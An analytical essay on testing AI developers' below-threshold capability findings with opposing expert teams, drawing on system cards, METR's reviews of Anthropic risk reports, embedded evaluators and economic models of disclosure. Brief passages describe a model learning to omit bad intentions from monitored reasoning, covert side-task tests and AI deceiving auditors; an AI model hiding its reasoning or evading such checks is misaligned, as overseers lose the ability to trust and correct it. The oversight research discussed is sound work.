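# Adversarial expert review of industry-supplied evidence: science courts, B-teams, advisory committees and AI capability findings

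## Developers' capability findings and the idea of testing them with opposing experts

Adversarial expert review tests technical evidence by appointing experts to argue against it. Governments have tried or considered versions of it for missile intelligence, nuclear reactors and medicines. With reactors and medicines, the firms selling the product had also produced much of the evidence that it was safe. Regulators of the most capable AI models are now in a similar position, because the company that builds a model also runs most of the tests of whether it is dangerous.

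In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a language model called Claude Mythos 5.1 with a technical report, the *System Card* (2026). The company uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. It treated the model as having reached the first, CB-1, meaning that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known kind of weapon. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

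A conclusion of this sort, about what a model can or cannot do, is a capability finding. CB-2 is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt are supposed to apply, and Anthropic's conclusion about it is a below-threshold finding. Other developers report in the same form. In OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a biology model, the company placed the model at its "High" level but below "Critical". Below-threshold findings deserve the closest look, since they are what allows a release to go ahead without the heavier precautions. (Anthropic tightened its biology safeguards for Mythos 5.1 anyway, which lowers the cost of being wrong in this instance.)

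A regulator checking the finding has little evidence beyond the developer's tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, though outside firms built some of the biology tasks and graded some of the answers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks.

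The law leaves most of this in place. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer defines its own thresholds and publishes summaries of its own assessments, with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets or public safety. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice set and justify their own risk tiers under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* and report to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also examine models itself, but The Next Web noted in September 2026, in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, that there had so far been little practical evidence of how that would work.

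### How a developer arrives at a finding

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes common practice. The developer writes a threat model, chooses tasks, draws out the model's ability on them, scores the results, compares the scores with a threshold and then states a conclusion. Every step involves choices, and the developer's published report shows only some of them.

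A threat model describes who might do harm, how, and what currently stops them. In the CB-2 threat model, the attacker is a well-resourced team and the obstacle is a shortage of top specialists. If the real obstacle were something else, such as hands-on laboratory skill, the tests would measure the wrong thing however well Anthropic ran them. Readers can see the scenario Anthropic chose, but not the ones it considered and dropped, or any disagreement among its advisers about what the obstacle is.

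Developers can't safely test a model by having it build a weapon, so they use stand-in tasks. In one, Mythos 5.1 received RNA sequences with measured scores and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. In another, it predicted which altered virus shells would assemble properly. Anthropic also had experts try to plan attacks with the model's help and rate how useful it was. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used the term "construct validity" for what a good stand-in needs, which is that scores rise and fall with real-world performance. Construct validity is hard to achieve. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that slip past gene-synthesis companies' screening, partly because its automatic grader may pass designs that would never yield a working virus and fail some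 that might. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests in this area had quickly saturated, meaning that models score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Outsiders seldom see the test items and so have to take their quality on trust, though there are decent reasons for withholding them, since publication would spoil the test and might help an attacker.

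Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. Developers first choose which version of the model to test. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like inability on a score sheet, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. Anthropic's red-teamers, the people who tried to misuse the model, generally used an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed, and the company suspects its weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than those of the final model. Developers also choose how much effort to allow. On the RNA task, Anthropic made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

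Evaluators then have to turn the eight attempts into a score. Anthropic compared the model's average with the scores of 57 people recruited from the leading edge of the field. The average beat the group's 75th percentile, the first of the company's two thresholds for "notable capability", but did not reach the second, the best human's score. One of the eight attempts did beat the best human at prediction. Which figure matters depends on whether an attacker can recognise a good answer. A team with that ability will run the model many times and keep the best result, but other teams can expect roughly the average. Scoring software also affects the results. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology test, two older models swapped places, with Claude Opus 5 going from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences too small to be meaningful,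 but a comparison between models can depend on differences of that size.

The comparison with the threshold is arguably the least visible step. CB-2 is described in words, and no test score corresponds to it. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's marks of notable capability on the RNA task, the virus-shell task and two long virology tasks. The company regards those tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it based its decision mostly on the experience of the red-teamers, who found that the model rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans and gave numbers that turned out to be guesses. When the successor model, Mythos 5.2, also came in below CB-2 in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting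 such tests, want developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they fixed those conditions in advance.

Finally, the developer decides whether doubt should count for or against finding a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, it adopted stronger protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" a dangerous level of help to people with basic scientific training. For Mythos 5.1, it concluded that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold. These decisions apply different burdens of proof, so the same evidence could meet one but not the other.

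The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment. Relative assessments compare a new model with one already judged acceptable, bottleneck assessments test for a particular skill that attackers lack, and in threat simulations people act out a large part of an attack with and without the model. The finding on Mythos 5.1 is partly a bottleneck assessment, but it relies heavily on a relative one, which found that the new model does not significantly improve on the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. Anthropic had written that Mythos 5's position below the threshold was "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and the relative assessment of Mythos 5.1 can't be firmer than that judgment.

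### Why a weak test makes a model look safer

Unlike most sloppy measurements, which can err in either direction, poor elicitation can only understate what a model can do. Let *c* be the most that a model could do for a determined attacker, *s* its test score, and *T* the threshold, all on one scale. Barring leaked answers or a lenient grader, *s* is no higher than *c*, because a model can't show an ability it lacks. So if *s* reaches *T*, then *c* does too and the danger is real. If *s* falls short of *T*, *c* may still reach it, so the finding depends on the developer's argument that the unexplored gap, *c* − *s*, is smaller than the margin, *T* − *s*.

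The gap can persist without anyone cheating. A team with a release date tries the obvious prompts and stops when the score comes out below the threshold, though it would surely have looked for mistakes if the score had been above it. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers produce these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with in-house teams and outside evaluators under intense time pressure. They also warn about companies that report results only for the version with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets around the safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories to the EU code must use elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and that match the abilities of likely misusers.

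On the RNA task, the LessWrong critique estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources of Mythos 5.1. It valued the model's million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. For two to three hours of work, those figures give a ratio of six to fifteen, so the critique's estimate was, if anything, too low. Equal spending isn't quite the right standard either, because the attacker in the CB-2 threat model is a well-resourced team that would spend more than $50. Anthropic also tried a more generous condition, with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and a set of graded earlier attempts to learn from, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The scores therefore depend on how much effort goes into the task, and it is not clear where the improvement would have ended.

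Still, a bigger budget on this task would probably not have overturned the finding, which rests on the red-teamers' complaints about the model's weak ideas and poor judgment. Anthropic reports that better prompting and tooling eased some of those failings, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". An outsider would especially want to know how persistent and skilled that effort was. The critique agreed with Anthropic that the model is probably below CB-2. It also noted that the human-run tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three rating the chemistry. Two of those three thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero.

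### What an opposing team would add

In an adversarial review, a group of experts called the opposing team is assigned to argue against a claim and its evidence. The proponent is the party whose claim is under review, which for a capability finding is the developer. Some designs also include judges, who hear both sides and state what the evidence shows.

Review by an opposing team differs from more familiar checks mainly in what the experts owe to whoever appointed them. A peer reviewer reads what the authors chose to write and advises on whether it is sound enough to publish. Few peer reviewers see the raw records or repeat the work. An auditor compares conduct with a standard, such as whether the company ran the tests its own policy promised on the version it named. A finding can pass an audit and still be false if the standard was weak. California's law forbids materially false or misleading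 statements about catastrophic risk, but an honest report of a weak test is not clearly either. A neutral adviser weighs both sides privately and gives a best overall opinion. That is often what a regulator wants, but it leaves nobody with a duty to keep investigating once the proponent's case sounds reasonable. An opposing team has that duty, but it will produce objections whether or not the finding is wrong, so somebody else has to decide which of them matter.

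Adversarial review is also easy to confuse with red-teaming, which developers already do. Red-teamers attack the model, while an opposing team challenges the developer's finding about it, including the inference from the red-team results to the conclusion that the model is below the threshold.

An opposing team can do any of three jobs, and a regulator should know which one it is paying for. One is to bring out evidence that the proponent has withheld, for good or bad reasons. For Mythos 5.1, that might be the red-teamers' transcripts or a curve showing how the RNA scores rise with the budget. Even a clever team can do little of this job without a right to demand documents.

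Finding errors takes technical skill, time and preferably access to the model. An opposing team could rerun the RNA task with fifty times the tokens, or check by hand a sample of the DNA designs that the automatic grader passed and a sample of those it failed.

The remaining task is to judge between rival interpretations of undisputed evidence. In a planning exercise described in Anthropic's card, for example, teams of biologists working with the model and with experts in using it had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agreed that generalists "largely overcome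 the expertise gap in this scenario". An opposing team would say that this is very close to what CB-2 describes. The developer could answer that five teams are few, that a paper plan is far from a working weapon, and that the specialists still caught technical problems the model missed. Neither side has made a mistake, and more documents would not settle the disagreement. Someone has to decide what it takes to "functionally substitute" for a scarce expert, and whether this exercise is evidence of it.

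Four designs from outside AI divide these jobs differently. The science court was a proposal to have scientists argue opposite sides of a disputed question of fact before scientist-judges, who would rule on the facts and leave policy to others. In the Team B exercise of 1976, the US government gave outside experts the same secret intelligence on Soviet forces that its own analysts had used and asked them for a competing estimate. At the reactor cooling hearings of 1972–1973, outside groups publicly questioned government and industry experts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees are panels of outside experts who hear from both the manufacturer and the agency's reviewers, then give advice that the agency can reject.

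## What outside reviewers of AI developers' findings do now

METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier AI models and reviews what developers conclude about them. Since October 2025 it has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviews are a fair baseline for judging what an opposing team would add, because METR describes what it saw, what it asked for and how much control Anthropic had over the published text.

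### The finding on Claude Opus 4.6

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic said there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model able to do researchers' jobs could greatly speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Because it treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, it considered this enough evidence that the risk was low in those fields too.

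The evidence about entry-level researchers was thin. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) drew on evidence beyond the public report. Anthropic shared an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, the survey questions, and details of how it had followed up with respondents. METR also had its own estimates of the length of software tasks that various Claude models can complete, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. For each major claim, METR considered whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim,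 and whether METR itself agreed.

The survey fared poorly in the review. Its crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to tools and scaffolding (the software built around a model). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, which is far from "very low", Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

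The wording may also have pushed answers down. The title referred to ASL-4, the Anthropic safety level at stake, and staff were told in the introduction that their answers were a main input on ruling it in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Even so, five people initially gave higher answers, with three saying a replacement was likely and two saying it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Following up only with people who gave high answers can only reduce the number of high answers.

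METR also doubted that employees could make such judgements at all. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI changes their work, and it was even more sceptical of their guesses about the best a model they barely knew could do.

Anthropic's argument also had gaps that better survey answers would not have filled. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. Anthropic did not address this possibility. It also gave no argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted evidence comparing the fields. It did not investigate this deeply itself because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

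METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, mainly its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would be in roughly that position. It could commission tests like METR's beforehand, but it would have no record of public use to examine.

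Someone who reads only the summary table of METR's review sees "Agree" beside a finding whose published support METR thought inadequate. METR calls an issue "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion, and "significant" if it creates real uncertainty but leaves the conclusion standing. METR had other grounds for agreeing, so it rated no issue critical. It says that without those grounds it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

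### Two versions of one review

METR began reviewing Anthropic's Risk Report on March 6, 2026. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, then shared two versions of its review on April 27. The original version covers the report as METR received it, and the updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

The corrections fixed one significant problem and one minor one. The significant problem was that one of the five employees Anthropic contacted again had never directly answered the crucial question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", but had still counted the missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. The minor problem was that the public report omitted the word "modest"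 from its description of the survey question about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, which made the result sound stronger than it was.

Neither mistake was visible from the public report. In March, METR had reviewed a different Anthropic report that cited the same survey, and had objected that "0 of 16" overstated the result. It could do so because the model's system card disclosed the five higher answers. The missing answer came to light only in the later correspondence. That correspondence is a modest example of the first job described for an opposing team, bringing out evidence that the proponent has not published, though Anthropic supplied the evidence voluntarily.

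METR recommends that readers use the original version. This is sensible, because a corrected report beside a corrected review would make it look as if little had ever been wrong. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the finding nor the review applied to it.

### Checking answers and judging redactions

Two earlier reviews dealt with sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. In both, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low but criticised parts of the reasoning.

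For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Another was that METR's access let it elicit performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. These two assumptions address the problem of weak elicitation, because an outsider who gets a low score can't otherwise tell whether the developer knows how to get a higher one.

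To check for misrepresentation, METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, then sought interviews with staff who had not yet seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. The method is good, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, who gave no substantially different account.

The checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions might learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The first answer could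 have been an honest mistake. METR said at the time that it had taken many other claims on good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review.

METR also judges Anthropic's redactions. It considers their scope, whether the stated reasons for them are right, whether they balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the hidden material bears on any of METR's disagreements. In 2025 METR found the redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to describe in general terms some hidden information about how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, which Anthropic did. The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted all five on balance, though METR thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm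 and that "public safety reasons" was an incomplete label for another.

This lets a reader who can't see the hidden text learn from someone who has seen it whether it matters. But it covers only the passages marked as redacted. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed only in private correspondence, and some of it mattered. In one exchange, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out covert side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the company's other experiments.

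### Timing and control over publication

Each of these reviews came out after the model it covered. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and METR dated its review October 28. Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, the sabotage review in mid-March and the research review in May. METR said it would have been less confident in the sabotage finding, as in the research finding, without weeks of public use free of major incidents. None of the three reviews could have affected the decision to release, but they did improve the next report.

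Anthropic also read each review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. In 2025 it was informally understood that Anthropic would look only for leaks of confidential information, and the company made no changes. For the two reviews of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR said it hoped to drop in future. Anthropic did not use the veto. The only redaction concerned a minor issue, which METR reworded to reveal less about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor. Even an unused veto could make a reviewer cautious. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared.

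### Reviewing an argument and building a case

METR distinguishes reviewing a developer's argument from making a holistic assessment. In a review, the outsider criticises the evidence and reasoning that the developer sets out. In a holistic assessment, the outsider builds its own case for or against the risk, perhaps starting from a different threat model. A reviewer who follows the developer's argument can find every flaw in it and still miss a danger that the developer never considered.

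METR tried the second approach in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy, not for approval. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A company could leave the exercise quietly, which probably made it easier to recruit participants but would also allow a company with an unflattering result to stay out of the record.

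In November 2026 METR published both kinds of work on Anthropic at once. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public wording left out a good deal of the doubt in the private version. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private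 version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that reviewers with deeper access can be left unable to publish much of their evidence. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public had to take much more on trust than in the sabotage review of Opus 4.6, where the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert can't easily propose another without seeing the evidence.

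### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models are aligned, both during and after training. That autumn Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

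Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that a METR team had started work and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the METR team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. However, Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

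Accenture's work is to include red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model take shape in training, follow the decisions about building and deploying it, and talk to employees directly. This could solve the problem of timing. An evaluator who was in the building when Anthropic wrote its survey could have objected to the "<50%" option before anyone answered. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them. (Anthropic is paying Accenture itself, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that it would prefer pooled or government money.)

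Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whose authority comes from law, whereas Amodei describes Anthropic's commitment as voluntary and unilateral. Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also objected to METR's small staff and its social ties to AI companies.

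That criticism seems right about reviewers' power but too harsh about their usefulness. Three weeks after the embedded team's arrival became public, METR published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which a captive reviewer would be unlikely to do. METR could not make Anthropic act on that view, and it has never claimed that it could. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said that it had not meant to claim to be auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. Amodei also now wants more than promises, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed that legislation cover risk assessments, auditing and embedded evaluators.

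Existing powers to request outside review can go unused. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in Anthropic's governance structure, can request an external review of the company's risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

### Auditing, and the missing opponent

Auditing is the most developed proposal for making outside checks routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines it as a rigorous check by outsiders of whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and of how well its systems and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company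 tried to deceive the auditor. METR's early reviews, which depended on good faith, fell far below the top level. Embedded evaluators come closer to continuous verification, but constant presence doesn't by itself protect them against deception.

An auditor needs a clear claim and a standard to check it against, and both are scarce. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. In the case of the Opus 4.6 survey, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic surveyed 16 people and reported their answers correctly, and could have caught the miscounted one. Whether answers of "below 50%" justify calling a risk "very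 low" is a judgment, which an audit can settle only if someone has already written a rule for it.

METR did address that question, but it acted as both critic and judge. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning, considered the company's replies, weighed outside evidence that Anthropic had not relied on, and announced its own conclusion. That's a reasonable way for one organisation to form an honest opinion, but it left nobody with the task of making the best case that Opus 4.6 could soon do an entry-level researcher's job. A team with that task would have wanted to speak to the two employees who first said the model could already do the job, and to try the model on a junior researcher's actual assignments. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, which writes its own reviews of the company's risk reports, is perhaps the closest to an opposing team, but its members work for Anthropic.

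No one was responsible for deciding between the two sides, either. METR and Anthropic settled some disagreements in private messages and left others open. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that its team did not endorse every concern the reviewers had raised and preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. A company is entitled to do that with its own report, but a regulator who later uses the report and the review has to resolve the remaining disagreements alone, without having heard either side question the other.

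## Deciding whether an opposing side will improve the finding

Having a separate opposing team criticize a finding would cost money and take time, and would not always produce a better answer. Economists have worked out when rival experts with a stake in the outcome bring out the truth, and psychologists have tested parts of their answer in the laboratory.

### How rivalry brings out evidence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models parties who can hide evidence but can't falsify it. Competition between them may then be unnecessary for bringing out all the relevant information, provided that the person deciding is shrewd and well informed. Suppose a developer can either show a regulator its safety test score or keep it back. A developer with the best possible score will show it. The regulator can then infer that a silent developer has a worse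 score, so a developer with the second-best score will show it too, and so on down the scale until only a developer with the worst score stays silent.

People don't reason this far in practice. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that laboratory participants were not suspicious enough about undisclosed information, and that those holding it did not always disclose it. Behaviour slowly approached full disclosure when participants learned after each round what the other side had withheld. AI regulators seldom get that feedback. Silence is also ambiguous if the developer may have no result to disclose. When a developer doesn't report how its model performed with fifty times the token budget, the result may have been alarming, or the developer may never have run the test.

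Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the regulator's need to be shrewd or well informed beforehand. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, this works because somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is. If a model is above the threshold, the opposing team wants to prove it, and if the model is below, the developer wants to prove that. The regulator therefore only has to read what each side submits.

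All this assumes that somebody already has the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks how to get people to look for it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model. A decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. Anyone who investigates one of them finds hard proof with probability *x*. The decision-maker chooses an option if there is proof for it alone, and keeps the status quo if there is proof for both or neither. The decision-maker can't verify effort or evidence well enough to write them into a contract, so pay can depend only on the decision.

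Suppose *x*, the chance that a search succeeds, is 0.4, and a single investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. Investigating one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Investigating both earns it 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because discoveries on both sides cancel out. The second search doubles the work but adds only eight percentage points to the chance of a bonus. If two advocates each earn a bonus only when their own side wins, and both search, each raises their chance of a bonus from zero to 24% (0.4 × 0.6). Each advocate therefore needs a bonus only a third as large as the single investigator would need to make the second search worthwhile. A regulator with one neutral adviser has a similar problem, since an adviser who found strong evidence on both sides and one who barely looked may both recommend no change.

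Beniers and colleagues add that it can be cheaper to have the two sides search in turn. If both search at once and one finds something early, the other may stop because it can no longer earn its bonus. If they take turns, the second side's reward can depend on what the first side found. Capability reviews naturally have this order, since the developer reaches a finding before anyone attacks it. The bonus is harder to copy, because the model assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. A real team that earned more by overturning findings would be tempted to exaggerate, unless the regulator paid only for demonstrations that others could repeat.

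### What stops it working

In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block and colleagues tested what happens when only one side has access to the decisive evidence. In the adversarial version, two parties developed and presented all the facts to a passive referee. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation and the parties served only as witnesses. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a fact that would discredit his case. When only Mr. Wrong knew about it, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent had a clue about the fact, the adversarial procedure did better. METR had a clue of this kind when it questioned Anthropic's staff survey.

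Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argued from theory that the adversarial procedure is superior even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that when the decisive fact was never revealed, inquisitorial referees decided more accurately. Adversarial referees were more inclined to compromise between the two sides, which is of little use when the question is whether a model has crossed a threshold.

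An opponent can also make the developer less forthcoming. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models experts who may hold evidence and who bear a cost either for disclosing it or for concealing it. Suppose a developer has fairly reassuring results that would also be useful to its competitors. If it says nothing, the regulator will assume something worse than the developer believes, which may be reason enough to disclose when no other expert is involved. When an opposing team is at work, the developer expects the team's evidence, on average, to move the regulator part of the way back towards the developer's own belief. Silence then does the developer less harm, so it discloses less. The regulator gains the team's evidence but loses some of the developer's, and can end up worse off even though the two sides want opposite things.

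If concealing evidence costs an expert more than disclosing it, the effect reverses and an additional expert always helps. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that the US road-safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015, for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims, as an example of such a cost. Reducing the cost of disclosure somewhat is less dependable, because in the model this can leave a regulator with two experts worse off. A regulator that wants an opposing team would therefore do well to set a penalty for withholding test results first.

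Letting the sides question each other is not a complete remedy. Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, modelled parties who try to persuade the decision-maker that the opponent is hiding something. In the model, this made decisions worse, partly because both sides became less likely to gather information. A later version, *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, attributes the worse decisions to cross-examination "without appropriate safeguards".

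Unequal resources also do harm. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey had two adversaries pay for public evidence to influence a decision. As evidence became more expensive for one side, that side collected less and the other collected more, in theory and mostly in the laboratory. Demougin and Deffains (2008) likewise found in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that the parties' wealth limits adversarial investigation, whereas an inquisitorial system lets the state control all the spending. In AI, computing is sometimes affordable for both sides. At the LessWrong critique's price of $50 an attempt, eight attempts at the RNA task, each with fifty times the tokens, would cost about $20,000. The developer's bigger advantages are probably specialists' time and months of practice with the model.

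The theory is weakest when nobody can verify the claims. Beniers and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's (1982) result that, when a speaker can manipulate the information, communication improves as the speaker's preferences come closer to the listener's. Opponents appointed to attack a finding have preferences that differ from the regulator's. If a finding rests mostly on red-teamers' opinions, as it did for Mythos 5.1, an opposing team could hire red-teamers who disagreed, leaving the regulator with two opinions and no way to choose between them. The regulator would do better to have both sides submit their transcripts to graders who don't know which side produced them.

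### What happened in the laboratory

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested the claim that advocates investigate more thoroughly. They had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a case about a stabbing. Half were advocates, who were told to advance one party's interests and that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student had five chances to buy facts, at a rising price, and then chose which to pass on. The experimenters set the share of facts favouring the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

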